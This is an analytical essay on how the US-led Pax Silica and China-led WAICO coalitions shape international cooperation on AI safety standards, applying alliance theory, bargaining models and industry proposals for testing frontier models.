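# How geopolitical blocs affect international cooperation on AI safety standards

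## AI safety standards and the two coalitions of states

In international cooperation on AI safety standards, governments work with companies and expert bodies to try to agree on common rules for testing advanced AI systems, reporting what goes wrong with them and limiting what they may do. Meanwhile, many of the states that matter to this effort have formed two coalitions. The United States launched Pax Silica, a coalition on AI supply chains, in December 2025. China founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai in July 2026.

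Both coalitions are blocs in the loose sense of a group of states that coordinate policy with one another and against, or apart from, a rival group, whether or not they form a military alliance. Scholars of international relations disagree about how rival blocs affect negotiation between them. The disagreement matters here because American and Chinese companies build most frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. A standard that only one side observes would leave out many of these systems.

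### What a safety standard is, and who writes one

An AI safety standard is a shared rule or method for testing, reporting on or limiting AI systems to prevent serious harm. A company's private test becomes a standard only when others use it too.

Engineers write the methods for testing AI safety, and a laboratory can adopt one without any treaty. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, released a method called AILuminate in December 2024. Testers give a chat model thousands of prompts covering twelve categories of hazard, from violent crime to indiscriminate weapons. Other AI models classify each answer as safe or unsafe, and the share of unsafe answers determines the grade. Government testing institutes and technical standards bodies write similar methods.

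Incident-reporting rules come from legislatures and regulators. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Unlike a test method, this duty legally binds those companies and has a regulator to enforce it.

Ministers and diplomats write political commitments. At a summit on military AI in Seoul in September 2024, which nearly 100 countries attended, governments declared that humans, not AI, should make the key decisions on using nuclear weapons. The headline of Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) overstates the declaration, which was non-binding, though China still did not join it. A report by GPPi, a policy institute in Berlin, cites a count of more than 1,300 national and international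 AI policies, the vast majority of them also non-binding.

### Bargaining range and rigidity

Whether states can agree on any such standard depends on the bargaining range, which is the set of agreements that are better than no agreement for every party whose consent is needed. If *u*ᵢ(*x*) is what agreement *x* is worth to party *i*, and *d*ᵢ is what *i* can expect without a deal, the range is every *x* for which *u*ᵢ(*x*) > *d*ᵢ for every such party.

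Suppose two governments are negotiating how many weeks of outside testing a frontier model must pass before release. Government A would accept up to twelve weeks but thinks fewer than four would be worthless. Government B would accept anything up to eight, so the two could agree on any figure from four to eight. But if B has promised to sign nothing without its partner C, and C will not go above three weeks, no agreement is possible, even though neither A nor B has changed its position.

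Coalitions can also widen the range. If A's partners could withhold chips from B until there was a deal, B might accept ten or twelve weeks. A coalition therefore affects the range by changing which parties must consent and how much each loses if talks fail. These two effects can run in opposite directions, and much of the argument about blocs is over which is larger.

B's promise to C is an instance of alliance rigidity: the degree to which members of a bloc cannot stay out of a partner's quarrel, deal with the other side or leave. Rigidity is partly a matter of expectations and hard to measure, but some signs of it are open to anyone who reads the founding texts and watches what members do:

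- binding duties, which a member cannot drop without breaking its word in law;
- a ban on dual membership;
- a veto over deals with outsiders, whether it stands in a treaty or has grown up as a habit of asking the leading member first;
- the cost of leaving, which includes notice periods and debts but also the loss of whatever the bloc supplies.

### Pax Silica

Diplomats signed Pax Silica's founding declaration on 12 December 2025. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, leads the initiative. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* describes an effort to rival China in AI supply chains with governments that Washington trusts, and finds that the members' contributions complement one another. Japan and South Korea make semiconductors, Australia has critical minerals, Israel and the United Kingdom design chips, and Qatar and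 the United Arab Emirates bring energy and a great deal of sovereign capital. Some members had reason to resent earlier American policy, because a chip-licensing scheme of January 2025, which the Trump administration later dropped, had put India, Singapore and the Emirates in a second tier.

The coalition started with a handful of states and grew fast. In June 2026 The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, listed 21 members, counting the European Union as one, and the reported total has since reached 27. The June list includes the Netherlands, home to ASML, the leading maker of the machines that print advanced chips. According to the Atlantic Council, the Netherlands had earlier chosen to remain a non-signing partner despite repeated American overtures. Taiwan was also a non-signing partner.

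The *Pax Silica Declaration*, which is about two pages long, commits its members to rather little. They "encourage" joint work on software, frontier models, chips, minerals and energy, "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology, and undertake to strengthen "economic and national security cooperation". They also recognise the importance of cooperating to enforce their own policies for protecting sensitive technology from "undue access, influence, or control". The declaration does not mention China by name. It comes closest to a safety standard when it says that trustworthy systems are essential to mutual security and prosperity, but it sets no tests, reporting duties or limits for any model.

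That gap is partly deliberate. When 35 countries signed a separate declaration on AI opportunity at a Pax Silica event in June 2026, Helberg told them that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". The National reported that the dangers he described were threats to critical infrastructure and cyber security. The Atlantic Council lists the missing standards among the coalition's weaknesses, mainly because AI products that meet no common rules are harder to sell in another country's regulated market. It suggests that Pax Silica could become a de facto regulatory zone for AI.

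The coalition took a step towards firmer organisation on 15 November 2026. At a meeting of founders, the United States and nine partners (the United Kingdom, Israel, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates, India, Singapore, Japan, South Korea and Australia) signed the San Francisco Declaration, whose text Tulsa Today printed in full. Neither the EU nor any of its member states is among the ten. The signatories proposed five working groups:

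- pro-innovation policy frameworks;
- adoption of "super intelligence" in key sectors;
- supply chain cooperation;
- safe harbors and supply chain security hubs;
- security and resilience of "super intelligence".

Some participants use "super intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence, according to a footnote, so the group on security and resilience could in principle take up the testing of ordinary frontier models. The declaration does not give it that task, or any timetable. The ten did agree on what they must protect, defining sensitive technologies to include software, materials and knowledge whose theft, illicit transfer or misuse could harm the participants. A joint safety test with a Chinese institute would require sharing some knowledge about models. The declaration does not oblige members to ask their partners before taking part in such a test, but they might have to if the working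 groups turn this definition into common restrictions.

### The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries, including China, Russia, Kazakhstan, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where the organisation has its seat. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Eight more states, including Iran and Vietnam, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By 9 November, the Chinese Foreign Ministry counted 38 founding members, according to *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* by the Xinhua reporters 曹 and 孙 (2026).

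President Xi Jinping presented the organisation as a response to the Global South's call. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said at the launch that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, examines the WAICO agreement article by article. The agreement aims to make AI available to all, widen international cooperation in an open and non-discriminatory environment, narrow the gap in access between countries, and address the risks of AI jointly while promoting systems that are safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy. Safety is thus a stated purpose of WAICO, whereas the Pax Silica texts do not list it as one. The agreement also tasks WAICO with aligning and coordinating governance rules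 and technical standards. It covers only civilian AI.

It is unclear how much attention WAICO will give to safety. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, an analysis from a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, lists three work priorities: building AI capacity in developing countries, matching the supply of AI products with demand, and supporting the UN. Testing is not among them. SESEC also notes that most members have limited technical capabilities, and leaves open whether they will adopt Chinese-led standards by default. That worry seems fair, because a state without its own evaluators has little basis for contesting a test that China proposes.

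WAICO has modest power over its members. A Council of all member states makes decisions, and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council needs two thirds of members for a quorum and seeks consensus, but if that fails, two thirds of those present and voting can decide. With 38 members, a quorum is 26, and if all 26 vote, 18 votes are enough. Members owe annual contributions to the budget. Magliveras thinks the organisation might one day issue binding principles and guidelines without a new treaty, but he describes no power to inspect a laboratory, punish a member or compel a company to report an incident.

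WAICO also may not be able to act yet, because its agreement needs three ratifications to enter into force. China's legislature voted to ratify it on 6 November 2026 (Xinhua, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026). Three days later, the Foreign Ministry said China was the first state to ratify.

### The European Union and the United Nations

The National lists the EU as a member of Pax Silica. Unlike either coalition, the EU already has a binding AI law and a regulator to enforce it, which is why Magliveras expects it never to join WAICO. The United Nations includes nearly every state but has no binding rules on AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly set the terms for an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and the Dialogue held its first session in July 2026. Magliveras judges that these initiatives cannot lead to binding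 law, and he sees no discussion at the UN of a treaty to regulate AI. He is scathing about the UN generally, but his description of these initiatives matches their mandates.

### How rigid the coalitions are

By their founding texts, both coalitions are loose.

| Sign of rigidity | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Binding duties | None in the *Pax Silica Declaration*; members state intentions | Budget contributions; no duty to adopt a safety standard in the account by Magliveras |
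| Ban on dual membership | None | None; any state may apply, and the agreement sets no criteria |
| Veto over deals with outsiders | None | None in Magliveras's account |
| Cost of leaving | No exit rule | At least a year's written notice, and payment of what the member owes |

Kazakhstan belongs to both Pax Silica and WAICO, which members of a rigid bloc could hardly do. But the coalitions' texts are an incomplete guide to how tightly they bind their members, especially for Pax Silica, where a state that left would mainly risk losing access to American technology. Washington controls that access under its own law, and membership does not guarantee it. The National reported that in June 2026 the US Department of Commerce forced the AI company Anthropic to disable its two latest models for "any foreign national", which includes the citizens of every partner state. A government that depends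 on such decisions may defer to Washington even if no clause requires it to. China could gain similar influence over WAICO members that come to rely on its models and training programmes, though the organisation is too new for anyone to have observed this.

Neither coalition is a defence pact. Pax Silica's members have not promised to defend one another, and WAICO's remit excludes military AI. Some members have separate defence treaties. Japan, South Korea and Australia have them with the United States, for example, and Belarus and Kazakhstan have them with Russia. Those treaties could cause a dispute over chips to affect military planning, but this would be true even if the coalitions did not exist. Anyone who compares Pax Silica or WAICO with NATO or the alliances of 1914 therefore has to show that dependence on a supplier constrains a government much as a promise to fight does.

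### Three views and four questions

One view is that blocs make agreement harder, because each government must satisfy its partners as well as its rival and comes to judge every deal by what the other side gains. Another is that a strong coalition makes agreement easier, because a rival negotiates seriously only when it would lose something without a deal. A third is that states in opposing blocs can agree whenever they share a danger and can check that the other side is complying.

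The views part on four questions:

- Did rigid alliances close off bargaining before past wars, above all in the July crisis of 1914?
- Did the Cold War blocs hinder arms control, or did they help by giving each superpower the authority to negotiate for its side?
- Does digital deterrence, the threat of cyber retaliation, sabotage or lost access to chips and models, leave rivals as much reason and as much ability to bargain as nuclear deterrence did?
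- Have AI negotiations since 2023 in fact split along bloc lines?

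## The view that blocs shrink the room for agreement

On this view, blocs make agreement harder in four ways. A state that leads a bloc has to reassure its allies, which often means being firm with the rival. It may also need the allies' consent to a deal. It pays more attention to what the rival would gain. And states that might have mediated between the two sides have joined one of them. Political scientists developed these ideas to explain wars, alliances and economic bargaining, so applying each of them to AI standards requires further argument.

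This view has supporters in China and the West. In the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a group led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge objects to countries seeking strategic advantage through export controls and technological blockades. They write that this "zero-sum game mindset" leaves less space for international cooperation and makes countries less willing and able to take part. Chinese diplomats often call exclusive groupings "small cliques".

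*Global AI governance essential in a divided world* (Kettemann, 2026), a China Daily article by a law professor at Innsbruck, spreads the blame more widely. Kettemann already sees the outlines of competing technology blocs with incompatible rules. He thinks Chinese data governance, European "digital sovereignty" and American export controls all follow from the belief that AI is too important to leave to the market. He expects rival blocs to make the world less safe, because states would share less information and oversight while harms would still cross borders. Neither text measures how blocs affect agreement, so the case rests on the mechanisms they propose.

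### Reassuring an ally

Allies fear both abandonment, which is being left alone in a conflict of their own, and entrapment, which is being pulled into a partner's. *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (Snyder, 1984) argued that these fears limit how a state can treat its adversary. The state has to choose whether to support its ally and whether to stand firm against the adversary or conciliate it, and one choice largely settles the other. *The Deterrence-Versus-Restraint Dilemma in Extended Deterrence* (Zagare and Kilgour, 2006) restates the link, arguing that supporting the ally generally implies firmness towards the adversary, and that conciliating the adversary generally implies withholding support from the ally.

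When an ally doubts its partner and asks for proof of support, the partner makes a public commitment. The adversary sees the commitment as hostile, while the ally, now confident of backing, has less reason to compromise. If the partner later offers the adversary a concession, the ally's doubts return. Snyder points out that a firm, explicit promise gives a state more leverage over its adversary but less over its ally than a weak, ambiguous one. Sir Edward Grey, Britain's foreign secretary before the First World War, understood that Britain's tightening partnerships were provoking Germany. By Snyder's account, he could do little about it because he feared that France and Russia would abandon Britain if he tried.

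Zagare and Kilgour model the problem as a three-player game. A challenger makes a demand of a protégé, the protégé resists, and a defender decides whether to support it. In their hypothetical payoffs, the defender gets 1 from open conflict. If it abandons the protégé, it gets 2 when the protégé stays loyal anyway and 0 when the protégé leaves. If the challenger is certain to press on, supporting the protégé is worth 1 and abandoning it is worth 2(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance that the protégé leaves. Once *p* passes one half, the defender does better to accept a conflict it does not want. If the challenger might back down, an outcome worth 8 to the defender, support becomes attractive at a lower *p*.

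Neither AI coalition is a defence pact, so the two fears take other forms. A member of Pax Silica might fear losing American chips and models, or Chinese retaliation for controls that Washington wanted. In August 2023, after the United States had restricted sales of advanced chips, China put export controls on gallium and germanium, which manufacturers need to make chips. If Washington considered testing frontier models jointly with a Chinese institute, a partner that had given up sales in China at Washington's request could see the plan as a sign that Washington would trade away its partner's interests too. The easiest way to reassure that partner would be to drop the joint test.

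States that hope to join a bloc can be even harder for its rival to bargain with. *Fighting to Be Friends* models a prospective ally that bargains with a rival while a patron watches and decides whether to accept it as an ally. The prospective ally shows that it shares the patron's aims by refusing the rival's offers. If the alliance is valuable enough, it refuses every offer, so no agreement is possible even though the two bargainers know each other's positions exactly. One of the paper's cases is Mao Zedong's decision to fight the United States in Korea in 1950, after Stalin had presented the war as a test of his revolutionary credentials. Prospective allies also make concessions to the patron's existing friends for the same reason. Australia accepted Japan's economic recovery in 1951 partly to win an American alliance.

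Applied to AI, the model implies that as a coalition grows, applicants become more willing to agree on standards with its members and less willing to agree with the other side. This effect is probably small now, because a government that wants to show loyalty to Washington can sign a supply-chain declaration, which is easier than refusing a safety standard it would otherwise like.

### Allied consent

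Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, describes many international negotiations as two-level games, in which governments bargain with each other and with their own legislators, ministries and interest groups at the same time. Putnam credits John Dunlop, a former US labor secretary, with the remark that a bilateral negotiation usually requires three agreements, one across the table and one on each side of it. In Putnam's account, domestic ratification may be formal or informal, so a leader who expects a revolt at home can give up on a deal before any legislature votes.

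Putnam was writing about domestic politics, but his idea can be extended to blocs by counting allies among the groups whose approval a government needs. Two leaders with one ally each then need two more approvals, and each ally must also satisfy its own domestic groups.

The effect can be large, as in a hypothetical negotiation between states A and B over a safety standard whose strictness can range from 0 to 100. A accepts 20 to 70 and B accepts 40 to 90. A's ally accepts nothing above 50, perhaps because its companies would struggle to pass strict tests. B's ally accepts nothing below 60, perhaps because its own law already requires that much.

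| Who must consent | Strictness still open |
|---|---|
| A and B | 40 to 70 |
| A, B and A's ally | 40 to 50 |
| A, B and B's ally | 60 to 70 |
| A, B and both allies | None |

The range runs from the highest minimum to the lowest maximum. For A and B alone, that is 40 to 70. Adding both allies raises the minimum to 60 and lowers the maximum to 50, so no number is acceptable to all four. An extra veto can shrink the range or leave it unchanged, but it cannot widen it while everyone's limits stay the same. An observer who saw only the failed talks might well blame A and B.

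Limits can change, however. A could compensate its ally for accepting 60, or A and B could sign without their allies and accept the complaints. They could also add other issues to the deal. At the Bonn summit of 1978, Putnam's main example, Germany agreed to extra fiscal stimulus worth 1 percent of its national product, the United States to free domestic oil prices by the end of 1980, and Japan to pursue growth of 7 percent. The governments carried out virtually all of the package. Putnam doubts that they would have made these changes without the agreement, at least on that scale and at that time.

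Neither Pax Silica nor WAICO gives its members a formal veto over deals with outsiders, so any veto would have to be informal for now. One could develop in Pax Silica if the signatories of the San Francisco Declaration turn its definition of sensitive technologies into common restrictions.

The EU's AI Act could set a lower limit on the common standards the EU will accept, because the EU could hardly endorse one that excused companies from duties already in European law. Test methods that laboratories adopt on their own largely avoid this problem, since they don't need governments to agree to them.

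### What the rival gains

Even a government with no allies to consult may refuse a deal that benefits it, if the deal benefits its rival more. The political scientist Joseph Grieco made this concern for relative gains central to his argument about the limits of cooperation in 1988. No authority above states protects them from one another, so a rival that gains more today might use its advantage against them later. One can write the value of a deal to state A as

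*V* − *k*(*W* − *V*),

where *V* is A's own gain, *W* is its rival's gain and *k* is how much A minds the gap. If A gains 6 and B gains 10, the deal is worth 2 to A when *k* is 1, but −2 when *k* is 2. More generally, A accepts only if its gain is more than *k*/(1 + *k*) of B's, which is half of B's gain when *k* is 1 and two thirds when *k* is 2. When both sides have a very high *k*, only almost equal deals survive.

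Blocs plausibly raise *k*, although two hostile states can have a high *k* without belonging to any bloc. Once rivals have built coalitions against each other, they are less likely to become partners later, and each government starts to count what the other's partners would gain as well. In a looser system, a state that falls slightly behind one competitor may still be keeping up with the others.

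Beliefs about AI can push *k* very high. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", whose supporters expect AI systems to take over most of the work of AI research. Each advance would then speed up the next, and even a small lead would grow until the leader could develop weapons that neutralised everyone else's defences. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom the paper quotes, thinks it plausible that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive. A government that believed this would see a test as a strategic loss if it delayed its own companies by a few weeks more than its rival's.

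The same paper also describes an "extinction doctrine", whose supporters agree that AI could become this powerful but expect people to lose control of it. If they are right, neither side gains anything by developing it first, and the comparison between *V* and *W* no longer matters. How much governments worry about relative gains therefore depends partly on which danger they find more credible.

In American policy, calls to race China already conflict with calls for joint work on AI safety. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group at Georgia Tech, contrasts a narrative of safety through global collective action with a race narrative, in which safety rules are roadblocks and China is an adversary to beat. It discusses *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter in which 1,324 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support international tools for slowing automated AI development.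 That would need China's cooperation, yet Anthropic, some of whose staff backed the letter, wants to deny China advanced chips. The Internet Governance Project calls this position incoherent. That is too strong, because a government can restrict a rival's chips and still bargain with it over testing, though it must persuade the rival that the tests are not another restriction.

Relative gains should matter most for limits on capability and for tests that reveal how a model works, because one side might lose more than the other. They should matter less for a standard that burdens both sides about equally, but distrust makes it hard to tell which kind of standard is being proposed. Kettemann writes that in a period of rivalry, "cooperation is easily framed as a concession, and transparency as a risk".

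### Go-betweens and cross-cutting ties

Deutsch and Singer (1964), in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, expected war to become less frequent and less intense as the world moved from two centres of power to many. They based this partly on the number of relationships between states. *N* independent states form *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, so five states have ten relationships. If the five form two blocs whose members always act together, only the relationship between the blocs remains.

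*Bipolarity and War*, by Wayman, describes the argument that a world of two blocs makes lasting hostility more likely because every conflict sets the same sides against each other. On this view, when states have many relationships, an enemy on one issue becomes an ally on another. Each state also has to divide its attention, so arms races have less chance to escalate.

Wayman adds that tight blocs leave few states able to act as go-betweens. States with fairly good relations on both sides can offer a neutral meeting place, as France did for the United States and North Vietnam in 1968. They can also propose terms that each side would reject if the other had suggested them, and occasionally both sides let them decide a dispute.

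For AI standards, a state with capable evaluators could host joint tests or hold confidential results from both sides. Singapore is an obvious candidate. It has published two AI governance frameworks, according to the World Internet Conference group, but it is also one of the ten signatories in San Francisco. It could still be a useful mediator as a member, unless shared restrictions barred it from handling the relevant model information or Chinese officials stopped trusting it.

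The historical evidence for this mechanism is mixed. Wayman compared wars among the major powers between 1815 and 1965 with how tightly their alliances clustered. Tighter clustering went with a greater likelihood of war in the twentieth century but not in the nineteenth. Wayman also found that concentrating power in two states went with smaller wars in both centuries, so the effect of two blocs depends on whether they are defined by power or by alliances. These are correlations about war, which is much more severe than a failure to agree on a test method. Haas (1970), discussing the wider dispute over bipolar systems, placed Deutsch and Singer's hypothesis among many *a priori* arguments.

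Cross-cutting ties can also make relations worse. Wayman's example is the Soviet Union, which armed militant Arab states against Israel to gain influence in a region that disliked Soviet communism. By the same logic, Washington or Beijing could offer chips or models to a state between the coalitions to pull it away from the other side, and the two would then compete for the go-between.

Ties across the AI divide also remain. The Internet Governance Project notes that the semiconductor supply chain runs through South Korea, Japan, Taiwan and China, and that inexpensive Chinese models have business customers. Kazakhstan belongs to both coalitions. Wayman calls a system tightly clustered only when very few or no states play intermediate roles, and AI has not reached that point.

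### When allies restrain a leader or press it to negotiate

The main objection to this view is that allies can also make deals easier. Germany allied with Austria-Hungary in 1879 partly to encourage it to settle its dispute with Russia over the Balkans, and by 1881 all three belonged to the Three Emperors' League. Zagare and Kilgour count that policy as a success. In 1956 the United States restrained its allies Britain and France after they seized the Suez Canal. Benson and Ramsay (2013) add that when an alliance emboldens its members, their boldness may deter an aggressor and reduce the risk of conflict.

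Smaller partners can press a leader too. Before the Bonn summit, some American negotiators asked foreign governments to put more pressure on Washington to cut oil imports, because they wanted a tougher energy policy than the president's political aides would accept. But Putnam concludes that foreign pressure worked only because a powerful minority inside each government already wanted the policy. Allies who want Washington to accept an AI standard would need supporters inside the administration.

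Which effect dominates depends largely on how much the allies depend on one another. Snyder found the alliance dilemma more severe when several powers need each other than when two superpowers lead much weaker allies. During the Cold War, the United States could conciliate the Soviet Union with less fear of abandonment than Grey had felt, because its European allies needed it far more than it needed any one of them. Snyder connects this to the political scientist Kenneth Waltz's axiom that states that can change partners have to pursue rigid strategies, while fixed alliances leave their leaders more flexible.

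Waltz's point complicates the idea that rigid blocs prevent agreement. A member that cannot leave its bloc has little power to stop the leader from compromising. It has more power if it can leave or withhold something the leader needs. A binding veto also gives it more power, whether or not it can leave, because the leader then needs its consent.

In AI, the balance differs between models and chips. Few partners could offer Washington or Beijing a substitute for its own companies' frontier models, but Washington needs Dutch machines and East Asian manufacturers for chips. A partner's objection should therefore carry more weight when a proposed standard affects export controls than when it concerns only how to test a model. Zagare and Kilgour similarly find that a defender does best with an unequivocal commitment only when its protégé's threat to leave is highly credible. Otherwise, some ambiguity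 serves the defender better and leaves room to negotiate.

The allies' preferences also matter. An ally that would suffer from uncontrolled AI or a breakdown in trade has a reason to press for a deal and may be able to make refusal harder for the bloc's leader, while an ally whose companies profit from the rival's exclusion has a reason to oppose one. So blocs should shrink the room for agreement most when the leader needs its allies, the allies dislike the proposed deal, and they can block it or punish the leader for signing.

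### What the view predicts

Fewer agreements after blocs form would not be enough to confirm the view, because hostility between two leading states can produce both blocs and failed talks. In AI the timing helps a little. Both coalitions are too new to explain a negotiation that failed before December 2025, though an older alliance might explain it. If the view is right, four things should show up in the record:

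- Leaders reject or weaken deals that their own negotiators favour, and there is evidence that an ally's objection was a reason.
- Agreements across bloc lines become rarer or vaguer as the blocs tighten, by more than the worsening relations between their leaders would explain.
- Negotiators fail to agree on standards that would benefit both sides because one side would benefit more.
- Former mediators lose access or stop trying, and states with ties to both sides come under pressure to choose.

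The view would be weaker if Washington and Beijing adopted a demanding common standard while their coalitions were tightening, or if either government overrode an important ally's objection and kept the ally. Talks that collapsed over domestic politics or verification, with allies playing no part, would also weaken it. So would several years in which states such as Kazakhstan belonged to both coalitions without suffering for it.

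## The view that a strong coalition makes agreement possible

Supporters of strong coalitions can accept that allies slow a leader down and limit its freedom, but they think the advantages are larger. A coalition's leader can negotiate for many states at once and compensate a partner that objects. If the members control chips and markets that a rival needs, the rival also has something to lose by refusing a deal. Some of the best-known supporters run AI companies that could profit from restrictions on their Chinese competitors, which is a reason to look closely at how their proposals would work.

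### One negotiation instead of forty-five

When ten independent states form two blocs, the number of pairs falls from 45 to one, so negotiators have fewer talks to hold. Deutsch and Singer used the same arithmetic to argue that blocs are dangerous, because the lost relationships might have moderated conflict.

Blocs reduce the number of negotiations by less than it seems, because allies still have to negotiate among themselves. If two blocs have five members each and every pair of allies negotiates, there are 20 negotiations within the blocs and one between them. If members negotiate only with their bloc's leader, the total is nine. Even without blocs, ten states would not need 45 negotiations, one for each pair, because they can all sign a single text.

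Agreement is more likely when fewer governments must consent. Suppose each of ten governments has a 90 percent chance of accepting a draft, and their decisions are independent. All ten will accept it about 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). If two bloc leaders can sign for everyone, the chance rises to 81 percent. But if the other eight governments keep their vetoes, the chance stays at 35 percent even when they are grouped into blocs. The advantage depends on whether a leader can commit its partners, which is why supporters of this view often cite Cold War arms control.

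The United States has no authority to negotiate for the other members of Pax Silica. It may not need that authority to agree on limits for frontier models, because American and Chinese companies build most of them and the two governments could settle much between themselves. A system for reporting incidents or tracking chips would need dozens of states, so letting one government negotiate for many could save considerable effort.

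### Compensating an ally

Suppose again that states are negotiating a standard whose strictness can range from 0 to 100. State A accepts 20 to 70 and state B accepts 40 to 90, but A's ally refuses anything above 50 and B's ally refuses anything below 60, so no level is acceptable to all four.

Now suppose A can pay its ally. Each point above 50 costs the ally 2, and a deal is worth 3 to A for each point it is below A's limit of 70.

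| Strictness | A's gain | Ally's loss | Left over after compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 45 | 10 | 35 |
| 60 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| 62 | 24 | 24 | 0 |
| 65 | 15 | 30 | −15 |

At 60, any payment between 20 and 30 leaves both A and its ally better off than they would be without a deal. At 62, no payment does, so the payment reopens a range from 60 to just under 62. Suppose B compensates its own ally on matching terms, with B gaining 3 for every point above 40 and its ally losing 2 for every point below 60. The lower end then falls to just above 48. With both payments, the range runs from about 48 to 62, which is still narrower than the 40 to 70 that A and B would have had without allies.

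A leader can pay an ally to consent whenever the leader gains more from the deal than the ally loses. This favours rich leaders with a large stake in the outcome. Paying one ally also gives every other ally a reason to exaggerate its losses, and an ally may fear that the payments will stop once it has signed.

An AI coalition could offer chips, computing power or help with cyber defence in return for agreement. American promises of access would be more credible if Washington withdrew access less abruptly than it did in June 2026, when it cut off foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. Such offers may also fail to resolve some objections, since the EU, for example, could hardly waive requirements in its AI Act in exchange for chips.

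### Making access depend on compliance

Economists use the word "club" for an arrangement in which members share a benefit and keep it from anyone who does not meet their terms. If access to the club is worth *v* to an outsider, compliance costs it *c*, and its best alternative is worth *a*, the outsider should comply when

*v* − *c* > *a*.

Suppose an outsider values access at 10 and the burden of compliance at 5, for a net gain of 5. If it has an alternative worth 6, it will refuse. If the club recruits the outsider's other suppliers and the alternative falls to 4, the outsider will comply, but it will refuse again if a rival club then offers something worth 7. Two competing coalitions can thus reduce each other's influence over the states between them by making better offers, and China's promise to supply AI to developing countries through WAICO could have this effect.

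Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, explain why states might need such pressure to take safety seriously. They give each state *i* a "security utility" of

*U*ᵢ = *m*ᵢ − *ψm*ⱼ,

where *m*ᵢ is the capability of its own AI, *m*ⱼ is its rival's and *ψ* is how much it minds the rival's capability. They assume that work on alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend, slows the growth of capability. A state that takes more care then falls behind, so both states reduce alignment to the lowest level they can tolerate. The paper describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off.

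The formula alone does not produce that result, because it has no term for accidents. Catalini and colleagues describe this danger in words, explaining that a state fears defeat by its rival now, while the harm from misaligned AI lies in the future. To include accidents, suppose that skimping on safety raises a state's payoff by 1, lowers its rival's by 0.5, and adds an accident risk that lowers both payoffs by 0.4. A state gains 0.6 by skimping, whatever its rival does. But if both skimp, each ends up 0.3 worse off than if neither had. A coalition could reverse the incentive by withholding market access worth more than 0.6 from any state that skimped.

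Catalini and colleagues propose a coalition of democracies, which they call an "economic entente". Members would take "digital border measures" against AI services without a safety certificate, so foreign developers would have to meet the standard to reach the world's largest markets. Cryptographic records, such as tamper-proof logs and proof of which model version had run, would let a government check compliance without relying on diplomatic assurances.

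The proposal gives market access priority over chip export restrictions. Catalini and colleagues argue that export restrictions have gained time but will lose their force as developers learn to reach dangerous capabilities with less computing power. Market access would not weaken in the same way, but a government that cares mainly about military AI may not mind losing foreign customers. Their description of the coalition does not include an estimate of how large its market would have to be or a discussion of how an excluded rival might retaliate.

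### Proposals from the heads of AI companies

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed an "entente" of democracies in 2024. His *Policy on the AI Exponential*, written two years later, describes in more detail a coalition whose members would freely share chips and chipmaking equipment, deny them to adversaries, and coordinate their safety rules. For the United States, he wants rules that require independent evaluators to test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a model that posed unacceptable risks.

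Amodei wants the benefits of joining the coalition and the disadvantages of being left out to grow steadily. Democracies would join first. Countries that are "less naturally aligned" could follow if they met the coalition's standards, and ideally the whole world would eventually join.

Some of those standards go beyond safety. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression and protect civil liberties, and they would help defend one another against adversaries' AI. China could pass a test for biological risk without changing its political system, but it could hardly meet the conditions on repression and civil liberties while the Communist Party governs as it does now. The coalition therefore gives undecided states a much better reason to accept safety tests than it gives China. Mutual defence would also make the coalition more like a military alliance than Pax Silica is, so members would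 have more reason to fear abandonment and entrapment.

Amodei later proposed agreement with China as a separate step. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, sets out three steps that governments and companies need not take strictly in order. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators lasting access like that of an employee. Companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of AI progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible". Under this plan, China could agree to a limit without joining the coalition. But according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei still wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, so the deal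 would make China safer without giving it access to this hardware.

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, would apply the condition to models rather than to governments. His *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposes an American standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that polices US stockbrokers under federal supervision. The body would use benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier models. Developers would at first submit these models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, for tests of cyber and biological capabilities and for signs of deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the US market. The rule could apply to all frontier models, including foreign and openly released ones.

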